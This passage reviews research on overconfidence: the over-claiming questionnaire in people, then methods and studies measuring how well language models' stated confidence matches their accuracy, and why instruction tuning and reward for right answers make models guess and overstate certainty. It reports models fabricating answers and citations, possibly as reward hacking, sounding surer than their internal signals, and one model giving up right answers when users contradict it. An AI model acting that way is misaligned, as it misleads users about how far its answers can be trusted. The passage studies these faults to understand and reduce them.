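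Cevolani and Coraci argue that this preference is reasonable if the aim is to get close to the truth. They measure a range's distance from the truth by averaging the distances of all the values in it. Counting in whole billions, the values from 18 to 20 are 3.5 billion away on average, and those from 20 to 40 are about 7.9 billion away. The narrower range isn't always closer by this measure. In another example, the true value was 713, and participants preferred "600 to 800" to "800 to 850", which is farther away on average.

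The same reasoning could explain why people give ranges that are too narrow when they don't know the answer. If every whole number from 1 to 100 is equally likely to be right, a range with a 90% chance of containing the answer must include 90 numbers. By Cevolani and Coraci's measure, a single number in the middle is expected to be closer to the truth than that range, even though it has only a 1% chance of being exactly right. They conclude that many people who seem overconfident may be sensibly trying to approximate the truth.

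The wish to be informative may excuse the narrow range, but calling it a 90% range is still overclaiming if the speaker is less than 90% sure of it. A listener who needs to know the worst case, such as an engineer asking how high a river might rise, could be badly misled. The wish to be informative also doesn't easily explain why Moore and Healy's students were overprecise, since the scoring rule rewarded them for stating what they believed.

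Van Zant tested whether the wish to be helpful makes people exaggerate to others. In one experiment, 360 people guessed the weights of people in photographs by giving ranges meant to contain the true weight 90% of the time, but the ranges contained it only 61% of the time. They gave narrower ranges in public than in private only when looking like experts could earn them money. Helpfulness therefore does not seem to explain the extra confidence people express to an audience. It could still partly explain why their private ranges were too narrow, if people prefer informative answers even when nobody is listening.

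Rules can also reward risky answers, as when an exam gives no credit for a blank, and similar grading affects language models.

### Claiming to know things that do not exist

In most of these studies, people knew that the question had a right answer and might doubt their own answer. Researchers can also ask whether people know about something that doesn't exist, so any claim to know it is false. The psychologist Delroy Paulhus and colleagues set out this method in *The Over-Claiming Technique* (2003). Their questionnaire asks people how familiar they are with names and terms from subjects such as history and science. One item in five, such as "plates of parallax", is invented.

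The invented items let researchers separate knowledge from readiness to claim it. Someone who claims to know 80% of the real items may be well informed or may say yes to almost everything. If they also claim to know 30% of the invented items, researchers can use signal detection theory to turn the two percentages into a separate score for each trait. The theory assumes that each item feels familiar to some degree, and that the person claims to know it when that feeling passes a threshold. Familiarity is assumed to vary across items along a bell-shaped curve, with a higher average for real items.

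Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations. Bias, written c, is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between those averages. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.8) = 0.842 and z(0.3) = −0.524:

d′ = z(real items claimed) − z(invented items claimed) = 0.842 + 0.524 ≈ 1.37

c = −½ × [z(real items claimed) + z(invented items claimed)] = −½ × (0.842 − 0.524) ≈ −0.16

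A negative c means the threshold is below the midpoint, so the person claims knowledge rather readily. With the same sensitivity and a c of 0, they would claim about 75% of the real items and 25% of the invented ones. The table compares this person (Ann) with two others.

| Person | Real items claimed | Invented items claimed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Ben | 60% | 13% | 1.38 | 0.44 |
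| Cara | 95% | 30% | 2.17 | −0.56 |

Ben can tell real items from invented ones about as well as Ann, but he is more cautious. Cara knows more than Ann and claims to know the same share of invented items, yet her c is lower because c is measured from a midpoint that rises with knowledge. Comparing experts with beginners therefore requires both c and the share of invented items they claim to know.

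### Self-promotion or false recognition

Psychologists use "overclaiming" to mean any claim to know an invented item, such as "plates of parallax". In the narrower sense of reporting more confidence than one has, a person overclaims only if they doubt that they know the item. Someone who sincerely thinks they recognise it is overconfident instead.

Paulhus and colleagues interpreted the technique as a measure of self-enhancement, the tendency to see or present oneself too favourably. People who claimed to know more invented items also scored higher on other measures of this tendency. Ludeke and Makransky, in *Does the Over-Claiming Questionnaire Measure Overclaiming?* (2016), found little sign of this connection in a large community sample. Even a well-established connection would not show whether people believe their claims, because someone who overestimates their own knowledge may be sincere.

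Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning suggested in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015) that people partly infer what they know from how expert they think they are. They asked 100 people to rate their knowledge of personal finance and of 15 financial terms, three of which (including "pre-rated stocks") were invented. People who considered themselves more knowledgeable about finance claimed more knowledge of the invented terms. In further studies, this link remained after the researchers controlled for people's real knowledge, and when they warned people that some terms did not exist.

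To test whether feeling expert makes people claim knowledge they don't have, the researchers gave some people an easy geography quiz and others a hard one or none. Those who took the easy quiz thought they knew more about geography, and were more likely to claim familiarity with invented American places such as Monroe, Montana. The easy quiz gave them no new reason to impress the experimenter, so this result suggests that they sincerely but wrongly believed they recognised the places. Some of these claims may not be very unreasonable, because many American towns are called Monroe, and someone who knows this has some grounds for finding the name familiar.

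Overestimating one's own expertise can also make errors harder to correct. In a survey of 1,209 Americans, about 70% overestimated their knowledge of politics (Anson, 2022, *Americans' Knowledge Deficit, and Confidence Surplus, about Politics*). Warnings about common political falsehoods had no effect on these people unless they first learned how badly they had done on a quiz. The share might have been lower with an easier quiz, but the effect of the feedback suggests that many of these people had sincerely believed they were well informed.

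Researchers could separate the two explanations by adapting Van Zant's method to the questionnaire. They could ask people about the items twice, once when looking knowledgeable would earn them money and once in private, when they would earn money for each item they correctly accepted or rejected. If Ann's claims fell in private from 80% of the real items and 30% of the invented ones to Ben's 60% and 13%, her sensitivity would be the same but her threshold would have risen, which would suggest she had been claiming items she doubted. If she still claimed 30% of the invented items when every false claim cost her money, she probably believed she knew them.

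## Getting a confidence level out of a language model and testing it

To find out how sure a person is, researchers have to rely on reports, bets and repeated questions. With a language model, they can ask the same question a hundred times without the model remembering its earlier answers, and they can sometimes also see the probabilities it used to produce its answer.

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It calculates a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far. Software then picks one, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability goes to "Paris". When the probability is more evenly divided, asking the same question again can produce a different answer. Developers train most models further to follow instructions,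 and they train reasoning models to write out their working before they answer. None of this requires the model to calculate how likely its answer is to be true, so researchers have to get a confidence level some other way.

### Four ways to measure confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence level from a language model is to add an instruction to the question asking the model to write a number after its answer. ffrench-Constant and colleagues, for example, asked for a whole number from 0 to 100, and explained that 100 means complete certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among four options. Any model that can follow the instruction can give this verbalized confidence. But the number is also generated text, and it depends on how the researcher asks. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* that adding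 remarks such as praise or criticism to the prompt could raise a model's stated confidence without making it a better guide to the model's internal probabilities.

Another way to get a confidence level is to read the model's token probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, the researcher takes the probabilities of the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D" when the model answers, and divides each by their total so that they add up to 1. For an open question, the researcher can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of "true". Companies often withhold these probabilities. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, could not get usable ones for OpenAI's o3 or DeepSeek's models, and could see only those of the five most likely tokens for GPT-4o. The method also fails when a model reasons before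 answering. If it has just written "therefore the answer should be C", the probability of "C" as its final answer will be close to 1, however doubtful the reasoning was.

Researchers can also sample many answers to the same question and measure how well they agree. Answers can agree in meaning but differ in wording, so a second model usually judges whether they conflict. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, define a model's confidence in a sentence as the share of extra answers that do not contradict it. Semantic entropy, a more elaborate measure, groups the answers by meaning and calculates how widely the model's probability is spread over the groups. Counting contradictions requires no access to the model's internals, but generating 20 answers takes about 20 times as much computation as generating one. The method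 fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. For example, a model that has learned a popular myth may repeat it in all 20 answers and get a confidence of 1.

A person or a program can rate how assertive an answer's wording is from the finished text alone. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a table, based on research in psycholinguistics, to translate hedges such as "possibly" into ranges of probability. Other researchers have a language model estimate, from the wording alone, how likely a reader would think the claim was. Either method can give a wrong rating because an unhedged sentence may be a best guess or a claim to knowledge, and the text may not show which.

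### One question, four confidence levels

Suppose a researcher asks a language model when the Seven Years' War began, and the model answers "1754". The usual answer is 1756, but Britain and France were already fighting in North America in 1754.

| Method | What the researcher does | What comes out | Confidence in 1754 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a number | Asks how likely the answer is to be right | "90 percent" | 0.90 |
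| Token probabilities | Offers 1754, 1756, 1760 and 1763 as options A to D, with no room for reasoning | A 0.55, B 0.40, C 0.03, D 0.02 | 0.55 |
| Sampling | Asks the open question 20 times and lets the model reason | 14 answers of 1754, 6 of 1756 | 0.70 |
| Assertiveness | Shows readers the sentence "The Seven Years' War began in 1754" and asks how sure it sounds | An average rating of 95 out of 100 | 0.95 |

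When the model has to answer at once, it gives 1756 almost as high a token probability as 1754. When it can reason first, it often mentions the fighting in America and answers 1754, so its sampled answers agree more than the token probabilities would suggest. The sentence it writes contains no hedge, so readers who see only that sentence assume it is correct and can't tell that 1756 was a close second.

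The answer is wrong, but one wrong answer doesn't show which of the four numbers is the best guide. The researcher would have to compare the methods over many questions. Michael and colleagues did this for GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, and found that stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated than token probabilities. However, these models had reasoned before answering, which puts token probabilities at a disadvantage.

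### Two different faults

A model is poorly calibrated when its stated confidence doesn't match how often it is right. Its stated confidence can also differ from its internal signals, such as its token probabilities or the agreement among its sampled answers. If those signals reveal the model's actual confidence, stating more confidence than they support is overclaiming. But token probabilities and sampling can disagree with each other, so a mismatch with either one suggests overclaiming but doesn't prove it.

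A model's stated confidence can match its internal signals and still be badly calibrated, for example if its signals are at 0.9 and it says "90 percent" but is right only 60% of the time. Stated confidence can also be well calibrated without matching the signals, as when the signals are at 0.9 but the model says "70 percent" and is right 70% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities for 30 openly available models on eight tasks with fixed answer options. When they averaged each model's results on each task, the two measures had a correlation of 0.48. For individual questions, the correlation was only 0.135 on average. Models that state high confidence in general also tend to have high token probabilities, but the confidence a model states for one answer is only weakly related to the token probability of that answer. Users have to rely on the confidence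 stated for a single answer when deciding whether to trust it.

Part of the reason is that both measures cluster near the top of the scale. A model that nearly always reports 9 or 10 out of 10 can't convey small differences in its internal probabilities. Models trained to follow instructions were also worse calibrated than their base models, with an expected calibration error of 0.287 compared with 0.191.

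### Whether the wording matches the signals

Most people who use a chatbot never ask it for a number, so its wording matters more to them. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, had people rate how assertive 800 short texts sounded, then trained several models to predict the ratings. Their best predictor, a version of GPT-4o, had less than half the squared error of earlier tools. They used it to score how assertive GPT-4 sounded when explaining its verdicts on whether political statements were true. They compared these scores with an uncertainty score that GPT-4 assigned to each verdict, which they adjusted to fit known results. The correlation between GPT-4's certainty on this measure and how assertive it sounded was only 0.3.

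They also asked 467 Americans to rate such explanations. The ratings correlated at 0.59 with the predictor's scores but only 0.15 with the model's certainty. The 0.15 figure overstates the mismatch, because GPT-4o had rewritten many of the explanations to sound more or less assertive without changing the certainty behind them. Among the explanations that were not rewritten, the correlation was still weak, at 0.19.

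A correlation does not show whether a model sounds too sure overall, so later studies compare the levels directly. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a score that compares how sure each claim sounds with how consistently the model makes it when sampled repeatedly. The score is 1 minus the average gap between the two, with every level of sampled confidence counting equally. A model that sounds completely certain of everything gets 0.5, because its sampled confidence is on average 0.5 lower than its wording implies. Leading models typically get between 0.5 and 0.7, so their wording seems to match their confidence only slightly better than constant certainty would. But the score can mislead, because a model that made every claim sound 50% likely would get 0.75 even though its wording would not vary with its confidence.

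These scores assume that models use hedges as people do. Liu and Cohan tested whether models might instead use hedges consistently in their own way. If a model always used "perhaps" for claims it was 80% sure of, users could learn what it meant by the word. They told 13 models to use at most one hedge per sentence when unsure, ran them on 11 sets of questions, and calculated the average sampled confidence for each hedge.

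The code was unreliable. When GPT-5 answered new questions from the same set, the average for a hedge differed from the model's actual confidence by 0.11. On a different set, the difference was 0.26. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its hedges had such similar averages that they hardly distinguished levels of confidence. Most models' hedges ranked in a similar order across question sets, but only when the ranking included sentences with no hedge. Without those sentences, the average rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A reader can therefore learn more about these models' confidence from whether a sentence has a hedge than from which hedge it has.

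### Stated confidence and accuracy in recent models

Michael and colleagues, including the psychologist Don Moore, asked 11 models for numerical confidence on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate. Like people, they were most overconfident on hard tests and often underconfident on easy ones. The table gives average confidence, then accuracy, for five of the models, which date from 2024 and 2025.

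| Model | Law-school logic problems | School reading test | Judging supplied answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89 / 34 | 86 / 84 | 71 / 52 |
| GPT-4o | 86 / 36 | 79 / 93 | 76 / 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71 / 45 | 83 / 99 | 96 / 52 |
| o3 | 82 / 97 | 76 / 98 | 54 / 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98 / 97 | 93 / 99 | 60 / 52 |

The logic problems were hard for GPT-4o, which was overconfident by 50 percentage points, but easy for o3, which was underconfident by 15. For the last column, the researchers gave the model an answer, told it that the answer was its own, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. About half of these answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 was 96% confident on average, while o3's confidence was close to the proportion of answers that were right.

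Sorting tests by how well the models did can produce some of this pattern automatically, as it does with people. To avoid that, Michael and colleagues created LifeEval, in which the difficulty of a question does not depend on the models' answers. A model learns the sex of an American and an age that the person has reached, guesses the age at which the person will die, and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables then give the real probability. For a guess of g and a margin of r years, it is

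Σ (chance of reaching age i) × (chance of dying at age i, having reached it)

added up over every age i from g − r to g + r. LifeEval therefore supplies what most calibration tests lack, a good estimate of the confidence that a model should have in each answer.

When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the real probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%. Their confidence rose with the margin, but by less than the real probability did.

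The five reasoning models matched their confidence to their probability of being right much better than the other six. Their average confidence was 53.5% and their average probability of being right was 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for the others. They also used a finer scale, giving multiples of 5% in 61% of their answers, while the others did so in 91%. Some reasoning models may have memorized the life tables. Another model, acting as judge, found strong signs of this in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it found them in only one of 751 answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7, which still had an expected calibration error of 0.04, so memorization does not explain all the good results.

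ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested mostly newer models with ConfidenceBench, a set of 200 private questions in four equal groups. The groups cover spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate of the 15 models, but Claude Opus 4.6 very narrowly had the best Brier score. Two models with almost the same accuracy show more clearly that accuracy and calibration can come apart. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 69.0% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 69.4%, but their expected calibration errors were 0.096 and 0.198.

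Larger models in the same generation generally had better Brier scores. More reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort. Newer models were not always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.227.

On the unknowable questions, the stronger models usually stated 25% confidence, as if they were guessing blindly, but they were right much more often than that. The wrong options may have contained clues to the right answer, which would mean the questions were not completely unknowable.

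Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested still newer models on 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents. Each model answered every question in three runs with only the relevant documents in the folder, and in three more with many irrelevant ones added. The table covers two of the models and includes only the answers they gave with a confidence of 90 or more.

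| Model | Documents in the folder | Answers | Average confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Relevant only | 97 | 94.5 | 94.8% |
| Fable 5 | All | 81 | 93.5 | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Relevant only | 123 | 98.5 | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | All | 118 | 98.4 | 81.4% |

When it had only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave every answer a confidence of 90 or more, so its scores could hardly help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Fable 5 gave 20 answers a confidence between 80 and 89, and only 65% of those were right, so its lower scores were some indication that an answer might be wrong.

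The gaps may be smaller than measured, because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers over their format, such as "$8.4M" in place of "$8.4 million", which makes a model seem overconfident. When all the documents were in the folder, 72% of the six models' answers marked wrong had a stated confidence of 80 or more, compared with about 50% under a provisional regrading. The test also had only 41 questions, and repeated answers to the same question add less information than answers to new ones.

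### Changing the evidence

Calibration tests compare confidence with results. Researchers can also test more directly whether a model matches its confidence to the evidence, by changing the evidence in the prompt and checking whether the confidence changes as it should. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) derived four requirements from Bayesian theory in *From Evidence to Belief*. Supporting evidence should raise the probability of a hypothesis, conflicting evidence should lower it, and irrelevant evidence should leave it unchanged. Stronger evidence should also support a hypothesis more than weaker evidence.

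GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o received questions about science, trivia and arithmetic, with or without a passage of evidence. The irrelevant passages came from other questions, and a language model made the remaining kinds by altering the original passages. The table shows GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions.

| Passage in the prompt | Average stated confidence | Answers right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 | 73% |
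| Supporting | 0.986 | 91.5% |
| Conflicting | 0.875 | 67.5% |
| Irrelevant | 0.861 | 70% |
| Supporting, with conflicting sentences added | 0.977 | 90.5% |
| Right answer reached by guesswork or vague memory | 0.902 | 88% |

Supporting evidence raised confidence for both GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 on every subject. Conflicting evidence significantly lowered GPT-4o's stated confidence, but GPT-3.5's confidence on arithmetic rose from 0.74 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. Irrelevant passages usually lowered both stated confidence and accuracy, though they should have changed neither. Passages from a completely different subject did less harm than passages on other topics in the same field, perhaps because the models could more easily identify them as irrelevant.

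The results for conflicting evidence are hard to interpret because Kim and colleagues recorded the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave, even if the answer had changed. Suppose a model is 0.9 sure that animal cells get their energy from mitochondria, then reads a false passage and answers "chloroplasts" with a confidence of 0.8. The recorded confidence has fallen by only 0.1, but the model's confidence in mitochondria has fallen from 0.9 to at most 0.2. That could be a sound Bayesian update if the model had reason to trust the passage. GPT-3.5's growing confidence in wrong arithmetic could have the same explanation. This problem does not affect the results for irrelevant passages in the same way, since those passages should have changed neither the answers nor the confidence.

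The models' stated confidence and the agreement among their sampled answers were both higher when the evidence was stronger, such as when it came from a reputable source instead of an anonymous post. Token probabilities did not reliably rise with stronger evidence. But when a passage gave the right answer based on guesswork, the models often adopted that answer without a significant change in stated confidence.

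The experiment tested only the direction of the changes. A stricter version would tell the model how reliable each source is and ask for the probability of every option before and after it reads the evidence. A model that starts at even odds and reads testimony from one witness who is right 80% of the time should move to 0.8.

A user who just says "you're wrong" gives little evidence, so a model with good reasons for its answer should usually keep it. *Certainty robustness* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro's answers held up well under such challenges, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was extremely likely to give way when the user explicitly contradicted it. Yet Claude had tended to report more confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones, so a model whose confidence levels are useful may still abandon a right answer.

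### What users hear

A model whose internal confidence is accurate can still mislead people if its wording doesn't convey that confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The participants never saw the models' internal confidence, which the researchers measured from token probabilities. In an example illustrating the method, a model has a confidence of 0.46 in its answer, but a user who reads the explanation puts the chance that the answer is right at 0.95.

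People generally thought the answers were more accurate than they were. UC Irvine (2025) quotes Steyvers as calling this difference between what models know and what people think they know the "calibration gap". People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, only a little better than chance, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. That internal confidence was therefore a useful guide to which answers to doubt, but the models' explanations conveyed little of it.

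The researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of internal confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. With a more typical mix of easy and hard questions, people's trust might have been less misplaced.

In further experiments, the models began their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of their internal confidence. People's estimates were higher when the phrase expressed more certainty. Longer explanations also made people more confident but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

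Steyvers and colleagues selected cases in which the wording already matched the model's internal confidence, to see what would happen if it always did. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones more successfully. They chose the cutoffs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to suit their data, but report that other cutoffs gave similar results.

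Matching the wording did not help people answer more of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Most of them knew little about the subjects and went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right only 33% of the time, while the model's original answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

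## Why language models overstate their confidence and what retraining changes

Developers usually grade language models on how many questions they answer correctly, and they train and select models to score well. This rewards guessing, which helps explain why models answer questions they should decline. Their high confidence in those answers comes more from the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Further training can partly correct this overconfidence.

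### The incentive to guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students taking an exam. If a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess can gain a point but never lose one. Nine of the ten popular language model tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

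Their remedy is to announce a penalty for errors. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, an answer with a probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This expected score is above zero, the score for "I don't know", only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A guess with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should decline to answer. At 80%, the expected score is 0.2, so the model should answer.

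The table compares two invented models on 100 questions. Both answer the same 60 correctly. The first answers "I don't know" to the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets a quarter of them right.

| Points lost per error | Score of the cautious model | Score of the guesser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 1/3 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | −20 |

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show how ordinary grading can discourage developers from reducing errors. They had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer 4,326 factual questions twice and decline to answer if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also the number of right answers, so a developer seeking the highest accuracy would reject the method. When the researchers told the models the scoring rule they were using,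 answering twice improved the score at every penalty for errors they tried. It helped even with no penalty, when the models chose the better of their two answers instead of declining.

### What the incentive leaves unexplained

The argument accounts for why a model answers, but not why it states 95 percent confidence, because a grader who checks only the answer gives the same mark whatever confidence the model states. Even when the incentive leads a model to guess without hedging, the guess is an overclaim only if users take such answers as claims to know.

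Models also respond only weakly when the prompt changes the penalty for wrong answers. The four models above declined more questions as the penalty rose, but still far too few. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the double check, so they would have done better by never answering.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that ten other models responded even less to penalties for wrong answers. They varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 points and asked very hard questions from the test Humanity's Last Exam. The models kept answering almost everything, even when prompted to use their confidence to decide whether to answer. At a penalty of 10 or more, answering is worthwhile only with at least about 91% confidence. GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67%, yet at those penalties its decisions matched its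 stated confidence only about a quarter of the time.

This counts against the idea that models work out whether each guess is worth the risk. It is still consistent with the claim that training rewards guessing, because a habit learned under one scoring rule can persist when the prompt describes a different one. It suggests that developers would have to train models under the new rule, rather than just describe it to them.

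In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the incentive explanation. They argue that models invent facts because their architecture makes them always continue the text and learn which words go together rather than which statements are true. On this view, a model cannot detect its own uncertainty or learn when to decline to answer. As evidence, they report that an external checker stopped every false answer in their tests by comparing the model's claims with a structured body of facts and blocking those that failed.

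Models can learn to say "I don't know", because that is also a continuation, so the argument is too strong. There is also evidence that they say it selectively. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o declined to answer more often when its token probabilities indicated lower confidence, though nobody had given it a threshold. It declined about half the time when that confidence was 77%. The external checker shows that outside facts help, but incentives could matter too.

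A direct test of the incentive gave a mixed result. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested open models at several stages of training with 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Some questions had well-known sources, some had obscure ones, and the rest had no correct source. The rate of invented citations was 4.8% in base models, which have learned only to predict text, and 56.7% in models with further training. Asking for citations sharply raised the rate in the further-trained models. It lowered the rate in the three original base models but raised it in one added later.

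Before collecting any data, Naboulsi predicted that further training would make models invent sources more often, with the largest increase where invention was most tempting, but the results did not show this pattern. Models that have learned to follow instructions might also invent sources simply because someone asked for them. Naboulsi's answer to whether reward causes the invention is "possibly, but not proven", and settling the question would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

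### How further training affects calibration

Training scores a base model on the probability it gave to each token in a text, using the logarithmic score, which is a proper scoring rule. If a phrase continues one way 60% of the time and another way 40%, the model scores best by giving those probabilities.

Base models are fairly well calibrated but not necessarily truthful. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that a calibrated base model must produce some false statements even if its training text contains none. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern it could learn.

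OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 provided an early sign that further training harms calibration. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's token probabilities closely matched its accuracy. The match was worse after reinforcement learning, in which a model generates responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely.

Rewarding a model for right answers can make it overconfident. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and those are the true chances of each being right. If it samples answers in those proportions, it is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If it always gives the first answer, it is right 60% of the time. The reward therefore pushes the first answer's probability towards 1, while its chance of being right stays at 0.6. The model is right more often, but its token probabilities no longer show how likely its answers are to be right.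 *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a similar account by Xie and colleagues, in which imitating example text tends to preserve calibration and optimizing a reward tends to produce overconfidence.

Training can also reward confidence directly. Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which responses people will prefer, and use its scores as the reward. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites work by Leng and colleagues showing that reward models often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are right. This could explain why language models state such high confidence numbers, which the guessing argument does not explain.

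In experiments published in June 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the effect of training from the effect of the chat format, which uses markers to divide a conversation into the user's messages and the model's. They tested six open models on multiple-choice questions and calculated expected calibration error from the token probabilities.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned, no chat format | Instruction-tuned, chat format |
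|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Instruction tuning caused most of the increase in calibration error, raising the average from 0.062 to 0.193. The chat format added a further 0.027. Accuracy rose by about four percentage points with tuning and one more with the chat format. The tuned models were also worse calibrated when the researchers explicitly asked for their confidence.

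They then showed each tuned model a question with an answer, placed either in the model's own message or in the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Models were more confident when the answer seemed to be their own. The difference averaged 16 percentage points when the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to "true", 18 when they asked for a percentage, and 27 when the model chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high". The abstract's figure of "up to 26%" seems to refer to that last average. On the worded scale, the difference ranged from 2.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 46 for Qwen3 30B.

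It is reasonable for a model to be somewhat more confident in its own answers, because it normally gives the answer it finds most probable, and that is some evidence that the answer is right. But in this experiment the researchers inserted every option in turn as the model's answer, including the three wrong ones, so attributing an answer to the model was no evidence that it was correct. Presenting the answer as the user's improved calibration without retraining, though it is less clear that this would work as well on answers the model had chosen itself.

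### What researchers found inside the models

A model processes text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and blocks called MLPs, which transform the result. Researchers can record the numbers these parts produce, called activations, and change them to see how the output changes.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a language model that raise its stated confidence. They had Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. Where an answer was wrong, they replaced it with the right one and left the rest of the conversation unchanged. In some cases, the model's tendency to state high confidence was much weaker with the right answer than with its own wrong one. They used these cases to trace which parts of the model accounted for the difference.

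A small group of MLPs and attention heads, mostly in the middle and later layers, produced most of the signal for high confidence. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of that signal. Changing the ten most important components also improved calibration across a whole set of questions, including those the model had answered correctly. With the best settings, calibration error fell from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 for Llama.

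These improvements are less impressive than they look. If a model states high confidence in nearly everything, lowering all its numbers by the right amount will greatly reduce its calibration error without helping it tell right answers from wrong ones. The parts that Zhao and colleagues found may simply raise or lower all of the model's stated confidence together.

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) examined whether models contain better information about their accuracy than they report. They recorded activations from 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral, and had each model answer every question 50 times to estimate how often it got that question right. They then fitted a probe, a formula that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, to predict this accuracy. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B,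 the probe's output correlated with accuracy at 0.80, although nobody had asked the model about its confidence.

A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. Researchers compare directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity between the accuracy and confidence directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Adding activations along a confidence direction raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting them lowered it. In Llama, average stated confidence on mathematics questions ranged from 18% to 86%, depending on how much the researchers added or subtracted.

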